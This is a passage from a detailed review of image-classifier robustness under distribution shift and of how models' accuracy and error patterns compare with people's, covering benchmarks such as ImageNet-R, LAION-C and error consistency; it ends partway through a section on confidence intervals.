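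Dividing one accuracy by the other also makes the worse model look more robust. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses "effective robustness" to mean shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy. By that measure, the ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 39% of its accuracy on ImageNet-R and the adversarially trained one keeps 42%. Relative robustness gives the sensible result that adversarial training lowered accuracy on renditions by 4.7 points.

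Adversarial training may still help with renditions. Taori and colleagues tested another adversarially trained network, with added layers for removing noise from its activations, and found that its accuracy on ImageNet-R was 5.7 points higher than without the intervention. The two results differ too much to support a single verdict on adversarial training.

### Shops and clothes

On storefronts, the change of country did far more damage than any other. The figures are error rates from Hendrycks and colleagues:

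| Training | Same conditions | Old camera | 2017 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27.2 | 28.6 | 27.7 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.2 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 29.9 | 31.3 | 30.2 | 59.3 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 59.1 |
| AugMix | 26.6 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 55.4 |

The error roughly doubled in France whichever augmentation the team used. DeepAugment, which was so useful on renditions, made the network worse on all of these test sets. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that French shops differ visibly in architecture and design, while they found no consistent sign of the camera or the year in the pictures. Distorting colours and textures teaches a network to rely less on them, but it doesn't teach the network what French shops look like.

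Some of the increase in France could also come from the labels. Human annotators and machine learning models both helped to assign them, and if the models were less reliable for French businesses, some correct answers would count as errors. A human score for the same pictures would help to settle this, but the study doesn't give one.

On clothes, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 77.6 under the training conditions and 55.1 on average over the eight shifts. Small garments and heavily hidden ones were the hardest, at 39.4 and 41.2. Pretraining raised both the ordinary and the average shifted score by 3.2 points, so the gap between them stayed at 22.5, and the other methods barely changed it. The single-property view fits these results quite well, since a model that is better on ordinary pictures of clothes is better on unusual ones by about the same amount.

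Pretraining helped much more on one shift than on any other, which the average doesn't show. When nobody was wearing the garment, pretraining raised the score from 50.5 to 63.0. The reason may be that the larger dataset has many pictures of clothes on hangers or laid flat, though the study didn't test this.

### Whether any method helps everywhere

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no method they evaluated consistently improves robustness. Their summary table shows that every method failed to help in at least one case.

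The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the table. The team tested only augmentation on the storefront images, because they could keep each version of the dataset for just 30 days. The study therefore doesn't show whether a larger network or pretraining would have helped on the images from France. Pretraining on pictures from many countries is the obvious next test. The table's only minus for larger models comes from the clothing images.

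That minus also depends on what counts as helping. ResNet-152 scored 57.1 on the shifted pictures of clothes, two points more than ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues don't credit it with more robustness because its ordinary score rose by a similar amount. Judged only by accuracy on the shifted images, ResNet-152 did better than ResNet-50 on every dataset where they tested it. AugMix improved on the plain ResNet-50 on all six, including France, where it cut the error by 1.3 points.

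At least one method therefore helps everywhere, but probably none helps everywhere by a useful amount. AugMix's gain of 1.3 points in France is of little use to someone whose classifier is wrong on more than half of the shops there, and its gain of 5.0 points on renditions was no guide to how small the gain in France would be. The reversals between methods are better evidence than the column of minuses that robustness is not a single property, because they don't depend on how one adjusts for ordinary accuracy.

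### The dispute over synthetic tests

Corrupting photographs by computer is faster than collecting thousands of new ones, so much of the argument about robustness has been about whether synthetic tests predict performance on natural shifts. Taori and colleagues, who use "natural shifts" to mean datasets of unmodified images, found little evidence that they do. Among models with extra data or special training, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only about 0.25 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was close to zero.

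Hendrycks and colleagues had two replies. First, DeepAugment and AugMix alter images synthetically, yet they improved accuracy on real paintings and cartoons. Second, every method that helped against ImageNet-C's corruptions also helped on Real Blurry Images. The ten ResNets they compared rank in almost the same order on artificial and real blur, with a rank correlation of about 0.94 calculated from their error rates.

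The blur result is encouraging but limited. DeepAugment and AugMix reduced the average error on artificial blur from 65% to 45%, a drop of 20 points, but reduced the error on real blur by only 7 points. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate is uncertain by about plus or minus 3 points, so the four models with error rates between 54.2% and 54.8% can't be ranked. Blur is also only one family of corruptions. The study has no real snow, fog or low-light noise to compare with the simulated kinds, so its description of ImageNet-C as a proxy for real-world robustness in general goes beyond what it tested.

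Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their collection and confirmed the gain. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R. It had none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, so both groups were right about the datasets they had emphasised.

The wider set of correlations that Taori and colleagues report is also mixed evidence on whether robustness is one property or many. Each correlation measures how well robustness to a synthetic change predicts effective robustness on a natural test set.

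| Natural test set | Corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Neighbouring video frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |

The last row comes from a test in which a model must label the hardest of several frames that look almost alike to people. Neighbouring frames differ by tiny changes, much like those used in adversarial training, so a high correlation makes sense. Adversarial training doesn't address changes in an object's pose or background, and its correlation with ObjectNet is slightly negative.

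The low figure for ImageNetV2 needs some care because almost all the models had an effective robustness between −1.4 and 2.1 points there, which leaves very little variation for any synthetic test to predict. On ImageNet-R, some models reached 29 points. Among models without adversarial training or extra data, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with robustness on ImageNet-R.

A change's effect on the image thus seems to matter more than whether a computer or a camera produced it. Paintings, blur and noise alter textures and fine detail, and training against one often helps with the others. A different country or an unusual viewpoint changes the objects and their arrangement, and training on distorted textures helps little with either. This is an interpretation of a few dozen results, not an established law. It also fits the texture-bias hypothesis, but Hendrycks and colleagues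 note that texture can't be the full explanation, given the results on images from France.

### Evidence from 2026

Recent papers still use the same suites and usually report results on each separately. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), which tries to predict when a classifier is wrong, treats ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R as three families of shift and holds back ObjectNet as a further test. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses five suites, including one that varies only an object's location, size and rotation.

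Some methods now win on several suites at once. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) presents CDIM, a way of adapting CLIP to the test images as they arrive. CDIM had the highest accuracy of the CLIP adaptation methods compared on all four natural test sets in the study, but the size of its lead varied:

| Test set | Lead over Mint, the strongest rival | Lead over BATCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.7 points | 2.8 points |
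| ImageNet-A | 0.8 points | 6.8 points |
| ImageNet-R | 1.1 points | 6.6 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.7 points | 10.2 points |

The single-property view predicts a consistent winner. The size of the winner's lead varies, but this is only weak evidence against that view, since a method has more room to improve where accuracy is low. None of the four sets tests a change of country, the shift that augmentation failed to handle in the storefront study.

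Classifiers also still fail on realistic changes. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, found that plausible edits to the background, the weather or an object's material could make several families of classifier mislabel images.

In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether synthetic corruptions predict which images a classifier will mislabel when they are rephotographed. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that other researchers had displayed on a screen or printed and then rephotographed under many camera and lighting conditions. For each of 44 classifiers, they ranked the images it had labelled correctly by the probability it still gave the right class after corruption. They then checked whether the lowest-ranked images were the ones it mislabelled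 in the new photographs.

| How the riskiest 20% were chosen | Screen failures found | Print failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Response to artificial corruptions | 67% | 45% |
| Response to an equal number of natural transformations | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the clean image | 58% | 36% |

Picking images at random would find about 20% of the failures. Artificial corruptions are therefore informative about real photographs, and in this test they were more informative than the natural transformations. But Wei and colleagues predicted which images a given model would get wrong, while Taori and colleagues asked which models would do best, and a test that does one of these well can do the other poorly. The figures also cover only the milder conditions. A developer could use the ranking to decide which pictures to photograph first, but photographing only the top-ranked ones would miss a third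 of the screen failures and more than half of the print failures.

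## Which images are unfamiliar, and who recognises them better

ImageNet-R works as a test of unfamiliar images because ImageNet's annotators left out most drawings and paintings. CLIP and other web-scale models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of loosely filtered internet images, which include drawings and paintings. A high score on drawings is therefore better evidence that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet can recognise unfamiliar images than that CLIP can. Comparisons between people and networks have the same problem, since an image can be new to one and familiar to the other.

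### What out-of-distribution means

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) defines the relevant kind of shift as a change in how probable an image is in a given collection, P(X), without a change in how probable each label is to be correct for that image, P(Y|X). For example, charcoal drawings of dogs are very rare in ImageNet, but their correct label is still "dog".

The condition on labels excludes cases where the meaning of a label changes instead of the images. Suppose "football" means an oval ball in an American training set and a round one in a British test set. The classifier would get the round balls wrong, but we couldn't judge from those errors how well it recognises balls.

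Nobody can measure P(X) directly for photographs, which have 150,528 values each and almost never repeat, so researchers ask whether the training set contains images of the same kind. This requires them to decide what counts as a kind. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* instead grades altered images by how difficult people find them.

Under the usual definition, an image is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular training set. Renditions, such as drawings and paintings, make up between 0.4% and 1.2% of ImageNet's training images, depending on how strictly one counts (at most about 15,000 pictures). They make up between 8% and 14% of a collection of 200 million web images (at least 16 million). A cartoon can therefore be out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet but not for one trained on the web.

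### Did CLIP learn to generalise, or just see more drawings?

An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies 63.9% of the images in ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions such as drawings. CLIP did much better on renditions than networks trained on ImageNet, and many researchers concluded that it could handle unfamiliar kinds of image. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested the alternative explanation that CLIP had seen many drawings during training. They trained new CLIP models on selected parts of LAION, an open collection of captioned web images.

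In 2023, some of the same researchers had already removed about 12 million LAION images that closely resembled pictures in six test sets, and a CLIP model trained on the rest still did well. But deleting every copy of one cartoon lighthouse leaves millions of other cartoons, which can teach a network how cartoons depict things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues use the term "domain contamination" for training data that contain images of the same kind as the test set, even without duplicates. By their strictest count, about three quarters of LAION's renditions remained after the earlier removal.

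To remove all renditions, the team needed a program that could tell them from photographs. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, along with 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets. Pictures with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Collages and images consisting mostly of text went into a third, ambiguous group. The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled LAION images and set a high confidence threshold for accepting an image, so that 98% of the accepted images in a validation set were correctly classified.

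The photograph detector was so strict that it accepted only about 40% of the real photographs. The filtering still left 57 million images, which became LAION-Natural, and another 16 million became LAION-Rendition. The researchers also cleaned the test sets, because some "rendition" sets contained photographs.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch, each on 57 million images. The table gives the models' average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of photographs and seven of renditions.

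| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training without renditions gave less than half the accuracy on renditions that training on the random sample did. The mixtures are the best evidence that the missing renditions caused this, because they differ from LAION-Natural only in replacing some photographs with renditions. Replacing 13 million photographs lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point and raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points. The random sample is a less controlled comparison because it also contains many ambiguous images.

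These models are much weaker than OpenAI's CLIP, which trained on 400 million images. But their relative loss was about the same whether they trained on 4 million images or 57 million, so there is no sign that more photographs alone would close the gap.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates only an illusion of generalisation, which is a little too strong. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above guessing among hundreds of categories. Models that had seen more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score, so they had learned something about drawings from photographs. Leaving renditions out of the training data did not reduce effective robustness on ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. But those sets consist of photographs, and the team did not remove unusual photographs from the training data, so contamination could be inflating those scores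 too.

Where CLIP's ability came from matters for predicting how it will do on kinds of image that are rare on the web, though not for someone who only wants to label cartoons. It also matters for the comparison with humans. Most people have looked at drawings since early childhood, so their scores on ImageNet-R don't measure how they cope with something new either.

### When people were far ahead

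In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three convolutional networks on twelve kinds of degraded image, and people did better on nearly all of them. When the team trained a network on one kind of distortion, it could beat people on that kind but improved little on the others. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not help a network handle noise that changes every pixel by a random amount.

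Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues compared people with networks on ordinary photographs in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). They trained five people to use all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Only the newest networks were as accurate as the best of the five. The people lost almost no accuracy on ImageNetV2, while the networks lost some.

### Six distortions for web-scale models

LAION-C repeats the 2018 comparison with distortions that are meant to be unfamiliar even to a network that has seen much of the web. Li and colleagues took 273 photographs from ImageNet's validation set for each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat, fruit and musical instrument. They applied six distortions at five intensities, which makes about 131,000 images:

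- Mosaic replaces each small tile of the photograph with another picture of similar average colour.
- Vertical Lines redraws the photograph in short, slanted strokes.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the image sideways and misaligns the colour channels.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14-by-14 grid.
- Geometric Shapes scatters up to 1,000 squares, circles and stars over the image.
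- Stickers scatters up to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.

At the highest intensity, the shapes and stickers each cover more than 90% of the object.

Li and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that these images are less familiar than ImageNet-C. They easily found web images in LAION with blur, noise and the other ImageNet-C corruptions. The networks they tested did well on ImageNet-C but much worse, and much less uniformly, on LAION-C. And they measured how far each test set lies from LAION in the features of a CLIP network, using the Fréchet distance:

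FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ is the average of the feature lists for a set of images, Σ is a matrix that describes how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two sets with the same μ and Σ have a distance of zero. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

LAION-C therefore seems to be further from the web than ImageNet-C, but this doesn't show that its distortions are absent from the web. Low accuracy could just mean that an image is hard, and the Fréchet distance compares whole collections, so a few hundred thousand glitch pictures among 400 million would barely change it. Such pictures exist, and the team based its own Glitched distortion on a publicly available program for making them. Even a small share of similar images can raise accuracy. Only 8 to 14% of the random LAION sample were renditions,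 yet training on it more than doubled accuracy on renditions. Filtering out similar images and retraining, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did, would be a more direct test.

Some networks are also trained on a relevant task without being shown the distortions. Masked image modelling, a common training method, hides parts of a picture and trains the network to predict them. Li and colleagues suggest this may help with Stickers and Geometric Shapes.

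Li and colleagues also checked whether the distorted images still contain enough information to identify the object. They fine-tuned a large vision transformer, continuing its training on more than 336,000 other photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. On the most intense Vertical Lines images, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The images therefore do contain enough information, although a network trained on a distortion may use cues that people would never notice. As in 2018, success after such training isn't evidence of robustness, and Li and colleagues use it only to show that the test is solvable.

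### The best model against the best person

Nineteen students classified 600 distorted images each, for 11,400 trials in all. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and could earn small bonuses for accuracy. The viewing time was more than ten times that of the 2018 experiments, so it would be hard to blame poor performance on too brief a look.

The team tested 58 vision models on the same task, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of 48,000 images. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five intensities, where guessing would give 6.25%. EVA-G, a large vision transformer, had the best overall score. "Best model" means the most accurate model for each distortion among the 18 with full published results.

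| Distortion | EVA-G | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 53.6% | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 97.2% | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0% | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Average | 67.5% | 70.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

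GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the average person. ResNet-50, an older model, scored 19.9%, so people still outperform that earlier generation.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. However, the "best" columns don't compare them fairly. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the best person is chosen from about six people, while the best model is chosen from dozens. A larger pool tends to have a higher maximum even if its members are no better on average. If people's scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 58 people would be roughly 1.8 times as far above the average as the best of six. That would put the best person at about 64% on Mosaic, 65% on Vertical Lines and 85% on Glitched, ahead of every listed model by 7 to 10 points. On the other three distortions, the best person would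 still be far behind.

Comparing one model with the average student avoids the problem. EVA-G is level with the average student on Mosaic and Glitched, 10 points ahead on Vertical Lines, and between 24 and 47 points ahead on the other three distortions. The networks had the advantage of being trained on ImageNet's style of photograph and its categories, while the students had only a short warm-up. On the other hand, the team chose distortions partly because contemporary models did poorly on them.

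The large leads on Stickers and Geometric Shapes may be weak evidence of better object recognition. Li and colleagues think that when patches cover more than 90% of the object, some networks infer the label from the strips of background still visible. For example, water in the gaps makes "boat" or "fish" a good guess. Guessing from the background can produce a correct answer on this test, but it would fail for a boat on a trailer.

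Li and colleagues also report that networks and people make different mistakes. Error consistency, which is 1 for two observers who fail on the same images and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from about 0 to 0.4 between the models and the students. They take this as a sign that the models use less human-like strategies. But no two students saw the same image, so the experiment could not measure how consistent people are with one another. Without that figure, we can't tell whether 0.4 is far below the highest value any observer could reach or close to it.

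### What people gain from a longer look

Most of these distortions change an object's surface or cover it up. Rotating an object changes its whole outline, and the results were different. On the rotated objects that Ollikka and colleagues tested, people with unlimited time were almost never wrong, but even the best of the five vision networks was right only 70.1% of the time, despite training on 3.6 billion Instagram images. The networks' unfamiliarity with computer graphics doesn't explain these errors, because the same networks scored between 91% and 100% on rendered objects turned by no more than 10 degrees.

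Multimodal models, which handle both images and text, varied widely on the rotated objects:

| Model | Accuracy on rotated objects |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 with vision | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, but a model could score lower because any answer other than the two permitted labels counted as wrong. Gemini was already almost level with people in 2024. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that a chat model may be able to reconsider the picture given the two labels, as a person can. It may also have had different training data. We can't tell whether upside-down chairs are out-of-distribution for Gemini unless we know what it trained on.

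Some evidence suggests that the right training images would help. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) tested how well people and networks could find the object whose three-dimensional shape differed from the others. VGGT, a network that learned from several views of the same scene, had a normalised accuracy of 83.0%, against 78.9% for people. DINOv2, which supplies VGGT's first processing steps but learned from single images, scored 28.5%. The task doesn't involve naming anything, but the results suggest that much of the trouble with odd viewpoints comes from learning from single images.

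People's advantage on rotated objects almost disappeared when they saw each one for only 40 milliseconds, but even then people and networks failed on different objects. The networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, apparently because of its thin legs, but most people got it right. Many people confused a jellyfish with a lampshade, which the networks did not. Ollikka and colleagues think that hurried people rely on overall structure and networks on detail. With more time, people can gather more evidence and move their eyes across the object, and later visual areas can send signals back to earlier ones. With no time limit, people took about two seconds per image.

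Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, found a similar effect of time with photographs from ObjectNet. In one experiment, 25 people chose among ten categories and got 92% right after seeing each photograph for 200 milliseconds. CoCa, an image-text model from 2022, did about equally well. In another experiment, people typed whatever name came to mind, while the models chose from ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

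| Observer | Object cut out | Whole photograph |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 96% | 94% |
| People, 50 milliseconds | 83% | 71% |
| CoCa | 75% | 70% |

On whole photographs, people lead by 24 points with unlimited time and by one point at 50 milliseconds. The 24-point lead is probably too large, because Kul and Wills used only photographs that all eight volunteers in an earlier check had named correctly, and chose a third of the categories because older networks found them hard. But both human scores come from the same photographs, so the selection can't explain why people did so much better with more time.

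### Broken outlines, silhouettes and the newest models

Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, erased most of an object's outline and left only scattered dots or short line segments. Fifty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 12 categories. They got about half right when only 35% of the fragments remained. With all the fragments in place, people scored about 83% and ordinary networks about 15%, based on the researchers' fitted curves. Guessing would give 8%. Giving the networks 120 labelled practice images in the same style raised their score to about 44%.

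GPT-4o was close to human accuracy without any practice. Across 1,038 other models, the number of training images predicted performance well (correlation 0.81), and the type of network mattered much less. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that networks can learn to join fragments into a whole if they are trained on enough data. Larger web collections also contain more dotted and broken drawings, so the models may also have done well because they had trained on similar images, a problem called domain contamination. The test pictures were not public, which rules out exact copies in the training data but not similar drawings.

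In the most recent comparison on naming objects, *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including 23 closed commercial ones, on 80 silhouettes and compared their answers with published responses from ten people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those also made errors that agreed with people's errors as closely as people's agreed with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on that measure. The silhouettes have been public for years, so some models may have trained on them. The smaller vision networks, unlike the chat models, also had labelled silhouettes to practise on.

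On these naming tests, people no longer have a clear lead over the best models. EVA-G beats the average student on LAION-C, Gemini 1.5 almost equals people on rotated objects, GPT-4o is close to them on broken outlines, and most current models beat them on silhouettes. People with unlimited time did beat every network in Kul and Wills's free-naming experiment, but the best of those networks, CoCa, is four years old. No single model is best on every test, however. On ordinary ImageNet photographs with corrected labels, Kisel and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time and the specialised classifier EVA-02 90.0%, whereas on rotated objects GPT-4o was well ahead of every specialised network tested. None of these studies includes the models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in the autumn of 2026.

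### Naming the object and judging the damage

A model that can identify the dog in a blurred photograph may be unable to judge how blurred the photograph is. The two abilities even conflict, because a classifier that ignores blur completely will do well at identifying objects but retain no information about the blur. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested the second ability. It applied 27 distortions at five levels to 100 photographs and asked 18 multimodal models to pick the right description from four options, such as "Gaussian blur, level 3". One of the wrong options always had the right distortion at the wrong level.

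The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, got 61.9% right, and GPT-5.4 got 51.6%. Three people with experience in imaging answered 256 of the questions. They averaged 60.2% individually, and their majority vote was right 65.7% of the time. The best model did slightly better than the average annotator, and its score falls within the 95% confidence interval for the majority vote (59.4% to 71.5%). Low-level perception, which Goyal and colleagues present as a major weakness of current models, is by that standard also a weakness of trained people.

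GPT-5.4 was right on 72.9% of the strongest distortions but only 38.4% of the mildest, so it often missed damage that was barely visible. Writing out intermediate reasoning lowered accuracy in four of five comparisons between versions of the same model. Part of the difficulty is the scale, because a model can detect blur and still rate it level 2 instead of level 3.

People are still far ahead of models on tasks that require searching an image systematically. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions in 17 tasks, including counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six frontier models, solved nine questions (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 solved three. GPT-5.5 still solved two questions without the image, so some of its nine correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Counting regions requires keeping track of which ones have already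 been counted, whereas naming one object can take a single glance, so a high score on silhouettes does not show whether a model can count regions.

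## Equal accuracy, different mistakes

On most of the naming tests in the previous section, the best models are now about as accurate as people or more accurate, but that doesn't mean they see as people do. Suppose a person and a network each label 80 out of 100 pictures correctly. They may have missed the same 20 pictures, which would suggest that they find the same things hard, or a different 20 each. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to tell these cases apart.

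### Counting shared mistakes

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between two raters, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong. Suppose two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The agreement expected by chance is therefore

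c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the share of images on which they really are both right or both wrong, then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For two observers with 80% accuracy, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they agree on 76 of 100 images, κ is (0.76 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.25. For example, they might both be right on 68 images and both wrong on 8, compared with the 4 expected by chance. A κ of 1 means that the two observers fail on the same images, 0 means that their failures are unrelated, and a negative value means that they tend to fail on different images.

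Without the correction for chance, accurate observers would always seem similar. Two observers who are each 95% accurate agree on at least 90% of the images even if they never miss the same one, but in that case their κ is about −0.05.

The measure ignores which wrong answer each observer gave. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it an oven, that counts as agreement. A high κ also doesn't prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compare this to Quicksort and Mergesort, sorting programs that produce the same list by different steps. A low κ is better evidence of a difference, but even people who see in the same way make some random mistakes. The sensible target for a model is therefore the κ between two people rather than 1.

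### Why unequal accuracy limits the score

Although κ corrects for chance, it still depends on how accurate the two observers are. Suppose a person is right on 60% of the images and a model on 95%. The person gets 40% wrong and the model only 5%, so they must differ on at least 35% of the images and can agree on at most 65%. Chance agreement is 59%, so κ can't exceed (0.65 − 0.59) / 0.41, or about 0.15. It reaches this maximum only if the person also gets wrong every image the model gets wrong. If one observer makes no mistakes and the other makes some, κ is 0.

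Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more intuitive way to read κ. If two observers are equally accurate, and one copies the other's results on some images and answers the rest independently, κ is the share of results copied. In the example with two observers at 80% accuracy, copying a quarter of the results guarantees agreement on that quarter. They agree by chance on 68% of the rest, so their total agreement is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.76, as before.

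When the accuracies differ, κ is the copied share multiplied by

2p₁(1 − p₁) / (p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂)

where p₁ is the accuracy of the observer being copied. This factor is 1 when p₁ is 0.5, whatever the value of p₂. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend images that people get right half of the time, so that κ has the same meaning for every model. The ceiling remains, however. With people at 50% and a model at 95%, κ can't exceed 0.10, because a model that copied more than a tenth of people's results would also copy too many errors to stay at 95%.

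### Networks that fail like other networks

In 2020, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used error consistency to compare people with 16 standard convolutional networks, and separately with CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops inspired by the brain. One of their tests had ten human participants and 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the outline of one object with the surface pattern of another.

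| Pair of observers | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S had set a record on Brain-Score, a set of tests that mostly measures how well a model predicts brain activity. Yet it made nearly the same mistakes as ResNet-50, which has no feedback, and its errors were no more humanlike than those of AlexNet, a model from 2012.

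Networks also agreed with one another more than people did on silhouettes and line drawings. The highest agreement, 0.793, was between a 121-layer network and an 18-layer one. Networks with better ImageNet scores made errors more like people's on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or cue-conflict images.

### Seventeen image sets and 52 models

The larger 2021 comparison, *Partial success*, used the 17 sets of altered images described in the first section. Geirhos and colleagues tested 24 standard convolutional networks, eight self-supervised networks, five adversarially trained networks, five vision transformers and ten models trained on larger datasets, including CLIP. They left out the mildest version of each graded distortion. They also left out any version on which people's average accuracy was below 20%, because guessing produces no meaningful pattern of errors.

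The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 17 sets. The figures for people come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same benchmark.

| Observer | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 72% | 0.43 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
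| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1.3 million | 50.1% | 0.240 |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

By 2021, models had largely closed the accuracy gap with people, at least when people saw each image for 200 milliseconds. More training data helped more than any change of architecture. The gap in error consistency remained. Noisy Student was 11 percentage points more accurate than people, but its errors were hardly more like theirs than AlexNet's were. Even CLIP, the closest model, had much lower error consistency with people than two people have with each other.

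Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out why CLIP did best. The amount of data can't be the whole reason, since Noisy Student had nearly as much. To test whether CLIP had benefited from better labels, they used it to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs and trained a new ResNet-50 on them. The new model was no more robust than the ordinary version. Training on images with text wasn't enough either, because a CLIP model built on a ResNet-50 did badly on most of the altered images. The advantage seems to come from combining image-text training with a vision transformer, but it isn't clear from these experiments how.

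Training data also affects how similar two networks' errors are. On sketches, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two different designs trained on the same photographs, had an error consistency of 0.74. Two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Stylized ImageNet, its repainted version, had 0.44. On line drawings the figures were 0.68 and 0.10, though on silhouettes they were almost equal. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in those pictures but not elsewhere.

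Averaging also obscures a difference between the image sets. On five of them (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), people were more accurate than most models, and the more accurate a model was, the more its errors resembled people's. On the other 12, where many models were more accurate than people, the errors of more accurate models were no more like people's.

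Some of this split probably follows from how κ is calculated. The maximum possible κ rises as a model's accuracy approaches that of people, and falls as the model improves beyond it. But this limit doesn't explain the whole split. At the average accuracies in the table, Noisy Student could have reached a κ of about 0.69 with people, but it scored 0.169. The true maximum was probably lower than 0.69, because the accuracies were much further apart in some individual conditions.

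### How precise the scores are

The 2021 study ranked its 52 models without reporting how much the scores would change if someone repeated the experiment. Klein and colleagues estimated this by bootstrapping. They drew trials at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, until they had the original number, and then recalculated the score. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the scores as a confidence interval.

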